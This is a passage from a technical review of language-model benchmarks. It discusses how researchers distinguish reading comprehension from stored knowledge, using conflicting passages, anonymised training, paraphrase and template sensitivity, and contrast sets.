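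Comparing the datasets gives only weak evidence for that, because their answers differ in form. RepLiQA's workers could add details after the direct answer, and a short correct reply gets lower recall against a long reference. A better test is to remove the documents from both datasets. On TriviaQA, this made little difference to recall, which rose slightly for the GPT models. On RepLiQA, recall was poor without the documents. A high TriviaQA score with documents therefore couldn't show that these models had used the documents, although they may have.

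Stored knowledge can also affect how models rank, because a model can score higher on a benchmark of well-known facts by remembering more rather than reading better. On TriviaQA without documents, larger models consistently beat smaller ones from the same family. On RepLiQA with documents, they often didn't. For example, Command R did better than the larger Command R+. Scoring by recall favours wordy answers, which may explain some of these reversals.

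### Passages that contradict stored facts

Suppose a model answers "Mount Tambora" when it has no passage, but "Krakatoa" when it gets a passage in which Krakatoa caused the lost corn. The passage must have changed its answer. This is stronger evidence that the model used the passage than a correct answer from a true passage, which the model might have given without it.

If the model doesn't follow the passage, the result is harder to interpret. On the contradicting items, GPT-3.5 and one of the two GPT-4 prompts scored below 70 F1. Basmov and colleagues found that 93% of the errors were refusals to answer and 7% were stored answers, such as "the Euro" when the passage gave the Deutsche Mark as Germany's current currency. A model that refuses because the passage contains a false statement may still have understood the passage, but the refusal lowers its score.

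The distortion can also raise scores. When the false passages contained "might have" or "if", the correct response was to decline to answer, and most of the models did better on these passages than on the same sentences about invented people. They probably declined because the content was false rather than because of the "might have" or "if".

The way researchers make a passage false also matters. Replacing "Mount Tambora" with "Mount Etna" in the Tambora passage, for example, places Etna on the island of Sumbawa. Jeripity Venkata uses this kind of inconsistency to explain two conflicting results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names and found that models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent false passages and found that models followed them about 96% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different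 models.

In a new experiment, Jeripity Venkata gave five more recent models a single false sentence about each of 450 facts, such as the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it first answered the question itself and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed. A third test, on 100 of the facts, told the model to use its own knowledge and not the document. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false sentence:

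| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

In many of these cases, the model had no correct stored answer for the false sentence to override. Without any document, the five models answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. A further condition is more informative because it reports results separately for the facts each model had originally got right. In this condition, a single message repeated the model's earlier answer and presented the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 98.2% of 279 such facts, Claude for 93.2% of 234, and Llama for only 56.6% of 221.

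These results show that a passage can determine a current model's answer even when the model has a correct answer stored. They provide little evidence about how well the model understands harder texts, since the sentence contained the exact name the question asked for. They also don't show that the model uses the passage when the passage agrees with the stored answer.

A low percentage doesn't show that a model can't read, either. GPT-5.5's rate fell to 6.1% when it was told to use its own knowledge, though it could presumably read the sentence just as well as before. Some of Llama's resistance was also sensible, since one false sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of US senator Rand Paul.

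Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran simpler tests on 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often, though the pattern varied between model families.

They also measured what each model could recall when it wasn't given a false statement. The older Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name the author of any book in the test. When those models followed a false statement about an author, the statement wasn't overriding a stored answer. Without this check, researchers running a conflict test can mistake a model's ignorance for reliance on the passage.

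All 31 models were more likely to follow a coherent passage of about 120 tokens than the bare false statement, which fits Jeripity Venkata's explanation of the earlier results. The form of the question also mattered. Qwen3-14B's rate of stored answers differed by 95 percentage points between an ordinary question and an incomplete sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A single conflict score may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

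### Intervening on attention heads

Changing the passage shows that the passage affects the answer. To find out how, researchers can change the model's internal activations and see whether the model switches between the passage's answer and the stored one. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In 2023, Yu and colleagues identified some heads that promote the answer in the prompt and others that promote the stored answer.

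Later interventions showed that a head's role can change. Fouilhé and colleagues report that the ParaConflict team saw heads switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Changing several heads at once also didn't always produce the sum of their separate effects. These experiments give causal evidence that heads influence which source a model uses, but researchers can't rely on suppressing the memory heads to measure how well a model reads without its stored facts.

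Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into predictions of the next token. The stored answer and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Because they didn't change the activations, this shows where the preference becomes visible but not what causes it.

### Training without names

It may be easier to keep facts out of a model than to suppress them later. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other trained on the same text with names replaced by placeholders such as "PERSON184". Dates and numbers were left in. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model could keep track of a person without learning who the person was. The program that replaced the names missed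 an estimated 10–13% of them.

Cohen and colleagues then trained each model further on the benchmarks' own training questions. For the anonymised models, they also replaced the names in the test questions and passages, and restored the names in the answers afterwards. Two of the pairs got these scores on SQuAD and on LAMA, a test of short factual statements with a missing word:

| Pair and test | Ordinary, no passage | Anonymised, no passage | Ordinary, with passage | Anonymised, with passage |
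|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM 1.7B, LAMA | 33.8% | 3.7% | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SmolLM 1.7B, SQuAD | 27.5% | 1.9% | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3B, LAMA | 40.3% | 3.8% | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3B, SQuAD | 39.7% | 1.9% | 50.5% | 53.9% |

(The SmolLM pair trained on 20 billion tokens and the Llama pair on 2.5 billion.)

The anonymised models answered almost no questions correctly without a passage, but they did somewhat better than their ordinary counterparts when given one. In a separate experiment, replacing more of the names reduced recall. The average score without a passage was 34.1% with none of the detected names replaced, 20.9% with half replaced, 9.0% with three-quarters and 2.9% with all. Scores with supporting text rose slightly at each step.

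The drop in recall may partly come from the test, because nobody can say where PERSON184 was born without a passage, however many facts they know. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since an ordinary model given extra training on anonymised text still averaged 28.5% without passages. That score would hardly be possible if all the names in its questions had been hidden. The paper also reports an average of 2.9% for an anonymised model tested with real names, but that is identical to its score with placeholders, and the accompanying discussion covers only other tasks.

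The ordinary models' scores on SQuAD without passages are surprisingly high, given that the much more extensively trained OLMo models scored only 2–6% in Wu and colleagues' test. Further training on SQuAD's questions and a different prompt could explain part of the difference, but the difference is still a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

The placeholders may have raised the anonymised models' reading scores without improving their reading. A placeholder such as "PERSON184" shows that the missing name is a person's, which makes it easier to match a "who" question to a candidate of the right type. The ordinary models had to work that out from the name and its context. When Cohen and colleagues gave an anonymised model real names in a test of checking claims against evidence, its score fell from 93.8% to 89.6%. The placeholders therefore seem to have helped on that test, though the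 model did nearly as well without them.

Despite these doubts, the experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn to find answers in a passage without storing many facts about the people and places in it. We don't know whether this holds for large models. The experiment also doesn't separate reading from stored knowledge in general, because the models could still learn how frost affects corn, or that dimming the sun lowers temperatures. A model with that knowledge could connect an eruption in LOCATION3 to a lost harvest in LOCATION7. It couldn't determine whether the harvest was in North America, because the passage doesn't contain that information and the model would never have learned where LOCATION7 is.

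## What does it show when rewording changes the answer?

Language models often change their answers when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. This is called prompt sensitivity. A model that knows a fact, or can read it in a passage, should give the same answer however the question is worded.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the early findings. In 2019, Gan and Ng paraphrased SQuAD questions and found that accuracy fell substantially. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that language models often gave inconsistent answers to reworded questions about facts. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial changes in a prompt's format could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

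Suppose a model gets credit for "Mount Tambora" when the question is "Which volcano's eruption led to the loss of corn in New England?" It then loses the point on "The loss of corn in New England followed the eruption of which volcano?" Researchers have three explanations for results like this:

- The scoring is at fault. The model wrote "Tambora's eruption in 1815" the second time, and exact match marked it wrong.
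- Recall is unreliable. The model has stored the fact, but the new wording led it to write "Krakatoa".
- Only the wording was familiar. The model had learned to follow the first question with "Mount Tambora" and knew nothing that would help with the second.

### Grading for meaning

Hua, Tang and colleagues defend the scoring explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each benchmark and keeping the questions the same. A template is the text around a question, such as the instructions and the labels on the options. One template told the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbered the options and ended with "I select:".

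They scored the models in two ways. The conventional method ranked multiple-choice options by probability and scored written answers with fixed rules such as F1. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each written answer matched the reference answer in meaning.

On the harder half of ARC, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% by the conventional method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. With Gemini as the grader, it was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.)

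The template can explain a score of 25%, which is what guessing would give. A model that is about to write "I have chosen option C" assigns little probability to starting its reply with "C", so the ranking of the labels is very weak evidence of its choice.

Rankings of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and compared every pair of rankings with Spearman's correlation:

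ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical. For four open models, the average correlation on ARC rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when Gemini graded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. With four models, ρ drops from 1 to 0.8 if two adjacent models swap places, so when models have similar ability, the correlation can be low even if few answers change.

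Fixed rules can work as well as a model grader if they accept equivalent answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based method used software that treats different forms of the same expression as equal. The average correlation was 0.96 with either method.

### Could a lenient grader hide real differences?

With Gemini as the grader, Gemma averaged 90.3% on ARC, about the same as its score under its best template by the conventional method. The grader therefore gave Gemma no more credit than it could earn with a suitable format, which counts against the possibility that scores were stable because the grader accepted almost anything.

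Hua and colleagues also had three undergraduates grade 600 answers from each benchmark (50 questions under all 12 templates). The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with Gemini's (kappa = 0.92), so a lenient grader is unlikely to explain the overall result.

But in the undergraduates' grades, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, which can't be seen from the averages. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but the verdict changed with the template on more than a quarter of the questions.

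Grading mistakes could explain part of that. If each verdict had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 22% of questions would show at least one change over 12 templates (1 − 0.98¹²). The graders agreed with each other more on some benchmarks than on others, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining change came from the models.

### Verdicts that change while the average holds still

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. They produced the rewordings as follows:

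1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites a question, with a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as "formal".
2. A filter removes any version that shares 80% or more of its words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks that both versions ask for the same information.
4. A separate NLI model checks that each version follows from the other.

Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The tested models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't change an answer. For the factual tests, several model graders had to agree on whether an answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted.

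Average accuracy across all the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original, and always within 7.3. Verdicts on individual questions changed far more. Faghih and colleagues found that, for some models, the verdict on the original question differed from the most common verdict across its wordings for 23% of questions.

On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% by either measure, although the verdict changed on 89 of 385 questions. The reported rates imply that 22 answers went from correct to incorrect or not attempted, and 22 became correct. The other 45 moved between incorrect and not attempted, so about half of the changes didn't involve a correct answer. On SimpleQA, the same model was right about 1% of the time, but the verdict changed on 21.8% of questions, nearly always between incorrect and not attempted.

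The maths tests have no "not attempted" category. On MATH-500, Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, switched between right and wrong after rewording on 30 of 129 problems, again about 23%. GPT-4.1, the strongest model on SimpleQA, did so on only 4.9% of MATH-500 problems. Out of 1,040 SimpleQA questions, it lost about 45 correct answers and gained about 46, so its accuracy hardly changed.

Faulty rewordings probably caused some of these changes. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each rewording on GSM8K, the share of changed verdicts fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It stayed at about 22% for Mistral 7B, a weaker model.

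### Best-case and all-correct accuracy

Faghih and colleagues use two further measures to separate what a model can answer from what it answers reliably. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. All-correct accuracy is the share that it answers correctly in every wording. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Test and model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Best-case | All-correct |
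|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 8.4 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3 4B | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 70.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 | 48.9 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 4B | 35.7 | 38.6 | 63.0 | 16.9 |

(The maths results are less certain because the paper gives two sets of all-correct figures for them. GPT-4.1's figure for GSM8K is 70.0% in one and 87.2% in the other.)

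Subtracting all-correct from best-case accuracy gives the share of questions a model gets right only some of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, this is 14.1%. Hua and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark, and their human graders found that changing the template altered the verdict on 12% of 50 questions. Their sample was small and they changed a different part of the prompt, but the two teams seem to disagree more about how to describe the instability than about its size.

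Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows, and conclude that models often hold knowledge they retrieve inconsistently. Their conclusion is close to the claim that models have hidden knowledge. Like the encoding test, it relies on a lenient rule under which one success is enough.

### How luck inflates the best case

Best-case accuracy can overstate what a model knows. A model that knew none of the answers, but had a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten independent tries, would score about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). All-correct accuracy can understate it, since a model that knew every answer but answered wrongly on 5% of tries would score only about 60%.

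Real tries aren't independent, because a model often repeats its mistake when the wordings are similar. The inflation should therefore be smaller than this, but the best-case figure alone isn't enough to work out how much smaller.

Faghih and colleagues reply that lucky answers are very unlikely when a model must write an answer instead of choosing one. Someone who knows only that the capital of France is a city has thousands of cities to guess from. Faghih and colleagues also distinguish their method from repeatedly sampling answers to one prompt, because their models answered each wording without randomness.

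But when a model guesses, it favors some names over others. Asked about a volcano that ruined harvests, it may choose among only Tambora, Krakatoa and a few other famous ones, and rewording the question can change its guess even without random sampling. On TruthfulQA, the realistic choice is often between a myth and its denial, which makes a correct guess even more likely.

The results from weak models give a rough idea of how much luck contributes. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 0.6B correctly answered 30.4% of the questions it had originally missed in at least one other wording, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4.1. Such a small model succeeded so often that much of the gain on that test may come from guessing. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 recovered 20.4% of its misses, while Qwen3 1.7B with thinking recovered only 4.0%, although it attempted nearly four-fifths of the questions. GPT-4.1's guesses are presumably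 better informed, but blind luck is a poor explanation for a difference that large. The defence is therefore much stronger for SimpleQA than for TruthfulQA.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the supposed knowledge by having seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six got more answers right, but GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%, so paraphrasing mostly made it more likely to answer. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of recovered knowledge, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones.

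### Does a drop in accuracy reveal memorised wording?

If a model recognises questions from its training data, rewording them should lower its score. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found such a drop on about 600 multiple-choice questions from ARC. Two models with 7 billion weights answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged.

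| Model | Part of ARC | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% |

The drops are consistent with memorisation, but they could have other causes. The automatic checks tested whether a rewording was long enough and differed from the original, but not whether it kept the same meaning. Navarro Carranza checked by hand and found that some versions had added or lost information. He also acknowledges that the study didn't check whether the models had trained on ARC. Memorised wording can't explain why some answers went from wrong to right, though it could still explain part of the overall drop.

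### Rewording the right option and the wrong ones

In a multiple-choice test scored by probability, the wording of the answer options may also be more or less familiar to a model. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, studied this by controlling the information in models' training text. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it. For a comparison within English, they trained a third model on the same text translated into Spanish and back.

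The two English models were trained on the same information in different words. With 1 billion weights each, they scored 72.3% and 70.0% on the easier part of ARC, and 44.5% and 40.1% on HellaSwag.

The wording of a model's training text can determine whether its answer is marked correct, as one ARC question about preventing disease shows. The model trained on back-translated text gave the right option, "getting a vaccination", a log-probability of −16.2, compared with −9.3 for "taking antibiotics". When the right option was shortened to "vaccination", its log-probability rose to −1.6. The model trained on ordinary English gave the original wording, "getting a vaccination", a much higher log-probability of −7.6.

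Janeiro and colleagues then had Claude, a model from Anthropic, write up to five alternative wordings for each option. An option's score became the highest log-probability of any of its wordings. They call the full method ParaEval, and it rewords every option. As an experiment, they also reworded only the right option. These are the English models' scores:

| Test and model size | Original options | Only the right option reworded | All options reworded |
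|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9% | 61.3% | 48.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
| MMLU, 1B | 33.3% | 62.5% | 34.0% |

Rewording only the wrong options lowered ARC scores by about 12 or 13 points. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing, and that the models had the knowledge. They also call the score with only the right option reworded an upper bound, but that bound is generous because each extra wording gives the right option another chance to score highest. Suppose a model knows nothing and assigns scores at random. If the right option has six wordings and each of three wrong options has one, a wording of the right option will score highest 6 times in 9, or 67% of the time. With six wordings for every option, the chance returns to 25%. A 1B model's jump from 33.3% to 62.5%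 on MMLU is therefore about what the extra chances would produce, and is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

ParaEval avoids this problem. It reduced the gap between the two English models to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and on HellaSwag the gap reversed and shrank to 1.3 points. But removing an unfair difference between two models doesn't establish what either knows. On ARC-Easy, ParaEval changed 102 of the ordinary English model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

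Some of the answers that became wrong after rewording are strong evidence that the model relied on familiar wording. On one question, it correctly scored "They slow down" (−9.9) above "They speed up" (−12.5). With the wordings "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it scored them almost equally, at −8.2 and −8.1, and chose the wrong one. A model that had the knowledge of whether the speed went up or down should still have scored the correct answer higher.

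Gains from rewording are harder to interpret. In a question about ecological relationships, the tested model chose "mutualism" over the correct option, "parasite-host", until Claude reworded the correct option as "parasitism". Janeiro and colleagues count this as knowledge that the unnatural phrase had hidden. But if a familiar phrase can lead a model to a correct answer without knowledge, the model could also have chosen "parasitism" just because the word was familiar.

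Familiar wording matters partly because of how probability scoring works. On ARC-Easy, the English 1B model led the Spanish one by 5.3 points when the researchers ranked the answer options by probability, but the two scored almost the same (33.1% and 33.2%) when the models wrote their own answers. Four open models with 70 to 120 billion weights scored 3.0 to 7.3 points higher in English than in Spanish on ARC-Challenge, and 4.7 to 6.9 points higher on HellaSwag. ParaEval removed only 14% to 32% of these gaps. These models had not trained on matched texts in the two languages, so some of the remaining gap could be a real difference in knowledge.

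### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions, provided that the rewordings are as clear as the original questions:

| Test | Faulty scoring | Unreliable recall | Familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade written answers for meaning | The changes disappear | The changes remain | The changes remain |
| Compare the original with the average of new wordings | No difference once graded for meaning | Little difference | The original does better |
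| Ask related questions about the same fact | Mostly right | Often right | Mostly wrong |

On the first test, faulty scoring explains most of the large swings in average accuracy that come from changing a template. It doesn't explain everything, because verdicts on individual questions still changed with the template when people graded the answers and when Faghih and colleagues required several graders to agree.

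If recall is merely unreliable, the original wording should have no special advantage. The TruthfulQA results fit that prediction, with average accuracy changing by between −3.9 and +2.9 points depending on the model. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the average wording than on the original, which looks like an effect of familiar wording. But people and the automatic checks disagreed on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, and if those rewordings were faulty, they could account for the whole drop.

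None of the four studies ran the third test, which would be the most direct because there is no reason to expect a model that has only matched a familiar sentence to do well on related questions. If a model names Tambora in one wording out of ten, the test would check whether it can also say which harvests the 1815 eruption affected. Some definitions of knowing include consistent answers to such questions, but here those answers would be evidence about why a single answer changed.

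### Results from tests with passages

Most of these results come from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, ARC and the maths tests, which give the model no passage to take the answer from. The exceptions are Gan and Ng's paraphrased SQuAD questions and Hua and colleagues' tests on NarrativeQA, which gave models a novel or film script and a question about it.

NarrativeQA partly supports the scoring explanation. If the reference is "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", the answer is correct but its F1 score is only 0.5. When Gemini graded for meaning, the average correlation between rankings rose to 0.87, from 0.59 in the paper's table or 0.40 in its text. But the human graders found that GPT-4.1-mini's verdict changed on 17 of 50 questions. They also agreed with one another less on NarrativeQA than on any other benchmark, so some of these changes may reflect doubtful grading. Since only the templates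 changed, the result doesn't show what happens when someone rewords a question about a story.

Gan and Ng tested 2019 systems on reworded reading-comprehension questions. These questions come with a passage, so the model needs to find the answer there, not recall it. A reworded question often shares fewer words with the passage, so accuracy can drop because a system relied on word matching, even if it had never seen the original question.

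Researchers could ask current models each wording with and without the passage. If the Tambora answer changed only when the passage was missing, the problem would be in recalling a stored fact. If it still changed with the passage present, and people had graded the answers for meaning, the model would be failing to use a text that contained the answer.

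## Can test design separate knowing from answering correctly?

The simplest way to allow for cues is to subtract the points they could have earned. Suppose a model understands a share k of the test items and gets all of them right. It answers the rest from cues and is right with probability g. Its accuracy, a, is then:

a = k + (1 − k)g

Solving for k gives:

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If a model guesses randomly on the items it doesn't understand in a four-option test, it gets 25% of them right, so a score of 85% implies that it understands 80% of all the items. If a partial-input baseline, which sees only part of each item, scores 50% on the same test, using 50% as the guessing rate lowers the estimate to 70%.

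### What the correction assumes

The formula treats understanding as all or nothing. It also assumes that cues work equally often on the items a model understands and on the items it doesn't, and this second assumption can greatly affect k. A baseline of 50% could mean that cues reveal the answers to a third of the items and the rest of the baseline's answers are guesses (1/3 + 2/3 × 25% = 50%). If the model understands every item that has a cue, the cues add nothing to its score and k is 80%. If it understands none of those items, 33.3 of its 85 points come from cues and 5 from lucky guesses, so k is only 46.7%. The same two scores are compatible with any k between these values.

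The formula also assumes that a model given the full item uses cues the way the baseline does. In the SNLI results of Gururangan and colleagues, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 67.0% and DAM, which had the full items, scored 84.7%, so the formula gives a k of 54%. A model that understood 54% of the items and copied the classifier on the rest would get all the easy items (those the classifier answered correctly) right and 54% of the hard ones. DAM got 92.4% of the easy items and 69.4% of the hard ones, so it evidently didn't work as the formula assumes, and the 54% has little meaning.

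### Contrast sets

A better approach is to write items on which a system can't earn a full score by relying on cues. The items in a contrast set differ only by small edits, which usually change the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time. The system must judge whether a man named Tom Ransome is likely to drink every other night. He is likely to in the original passage, which describes him as "now a dissolute alcoholic", but not in the edited passage, where he "keeps very healthy habits".

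A system that ignores the passage has the same question and the same proposed answer both times. It gives the same verdict twice and is right exactly once. The same is true of any strategy that depends only on a cue the edit leaves in place. If a model understands a share k of the pairs and uses such a cue for the rest, then:

- accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2
- share of pairs with both answers right = k

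A model with 85% accuracy would get both answers right on 70% of pairs, and this share can be measured without estimating g. It can still overstate understanding, because random guessing gets both answers right on a quarter of the pairs it is used for.

Gardner and colleagues had researchers who knew each dataset well write edits for ten of them, at one to three minutes per item for most. In DROP, they had noticed that "2" is the most common answer to "how many" questions and that questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. They swapped dates, changed words such as "shortest" to "longest", and added steps to the reasoning. These are the results on four reading-comprehension tests, with one strong model of the time for each. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited item right:

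| Test and model | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ, RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP, MTMSN | 79.9 F1 | 54.2 F1 | 39.0% |
| Quoref, XLNet-QA | 70.5 F1 | 55.4 F1 | 29.9% |
| ROPES, RoBERTa | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |

(Quoref questions require working out whom a word such as "he" refers to. ROPES questions require applying an explanation to a new situation.)

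The model's scores may have fallen because the edited items are harder. To check, researchers who hadn't written the edits answered samples from two of the tests. Their scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES, so greater difficulty could explain nearly half of the model's decline on Quoref but only about a fifth on ROPES. Nobody made this comparison for DROP, where the model's score fell the most of the four tests. The extra reasoning steps are unlikely to be the main cause there, since MTMSN did better on items with added steps (67.5 F1) than on items with reordered events (47.3 F1). A model that relied on the order of the passage would struggle with reordered events.

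The consistency figures are hard to compare directly because the sets differ in size. A BoolQ set has about six questions, including the original. If RoBERTa's mistakes had been independent, it would have got every question right in only about 17% of sets. It did so in 59%, so its mistakes were clustered in certain sets. ROPES sets are pairs, and independent mistakes would give 15.5% (0.477 × 0.325), close to the actual 17.6%. If the originals in these pairs were typical of the test, RoBERTa was only slightly more likely to get an edited question right when it had got the original right.

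### Counterfactually revised data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowdworkers made similar edits for use in training as well as testing, but to film reviews and SNLI examples rather than reading-comprehension tests. Each worker got a text and a new label, and changed only what was necessary to make the label correct. One worker turned a negative review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight.

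A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals but 55.7% on revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. BERT's accuracy fell less on revised reviews, but on SNLI it fell by more than 30 points when workers had revised the premises.

With SNLI, how strict the test is depends on which sentence the worker edits. One premise describes an older man with glasses, and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which follows from the premise. That edit removed the word "no" along with the contradiction, so a system that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction could still get both items right. Revising the premise is a stricter test, because the hypothesis stays the same while its label changes.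 When Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on originals and revisions together, it did little better than random guessing.

### Edited questions and current models

There seem to be no published results for current models on either collection. The nearest evidence comes from logic questions. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. One base question states that rain always makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. Another question asks whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the answer. The other three keep the original answer but change the form, for example by adding a double negative.

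| Model | Base question | Reversed question | All five right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen describe the middle column as the share of families in which the model got both the base and the reversed question right. That can't be correct, because the figures for Gemini and o4-mini are higher than their shares for the base question alone. If the column shows accuracy on the reversed question alone, GPT-5.4 must still have got both right in at least 97.5% of families, so it clearly wasn't ignoring the word "not".

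The lower scores for answering all five questions correctly are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they look. Of the 47 families in which GPT-5.4 made a mistake, 25 came from a category with questions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" People also find stacked negatives confusing, and the study did not test people for comparison.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 overall. It improved on stacked negatives, but it began to answer "cannot be determined" on questions about "all" and "some", where its share of fully correct families fell from 92% to 20%. All 119 "cannot be determined" answers were wrong according to the answer key. If some of the questions asked whether a "some" statement follows from an "all" statement, that answer was defensible on those questions. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that any unicorns exist, so it doesn't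 imply that some unicorns have horns.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) comes a little closer to testing reading comprehension, because one of its tests, AR-LSAT, uses puzzles from the American law-school entrance exam that begin with a short passage of rules. When the researchers edited the questions, average accuracy barely changed, but individual answers did, including some from Gemini 2.5 Flash on AR-LSAT.

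Writing edits by hand is slow, which may be one reason for the shortage of new results. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes an automatic method in which a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different existing option becomes correct. Gardner and colleagues had advised against automating the edits, because a program usually can't detect that an edit has changed the answer unless it can already do the task. If the rewriting model misreads a passage, the new answer key will contain its mistake.

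### Checking the steps behind an answer

Edited items test how a model reaches its answers only indirectly, through the answers themselves. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) wanted more direct evidence. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, they argue that a competent system must give the right answer, rely mainly on information that a competent person would consider relevant, and keep doing both on unfamiliar material that a person wouldn't find difficult.

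They first wrote down the steps a question should require. To answer "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?", a reader must:

1. Recognise that the question asks for the smaller of two release dates.
2. Find the dates in the passage, 2003 and 1932.
3. Compare them and name the film from 1932.

For the last step, five models of the BERT family were tested in two ways. The first was an edit that reverses the answer, such as replacing "earlier" with "later". The second was a saliency score, which estimates how much each token contributed to the model's answer. If the model compares the dates as intended, "earlier" should score higher than unimportant words in the question.

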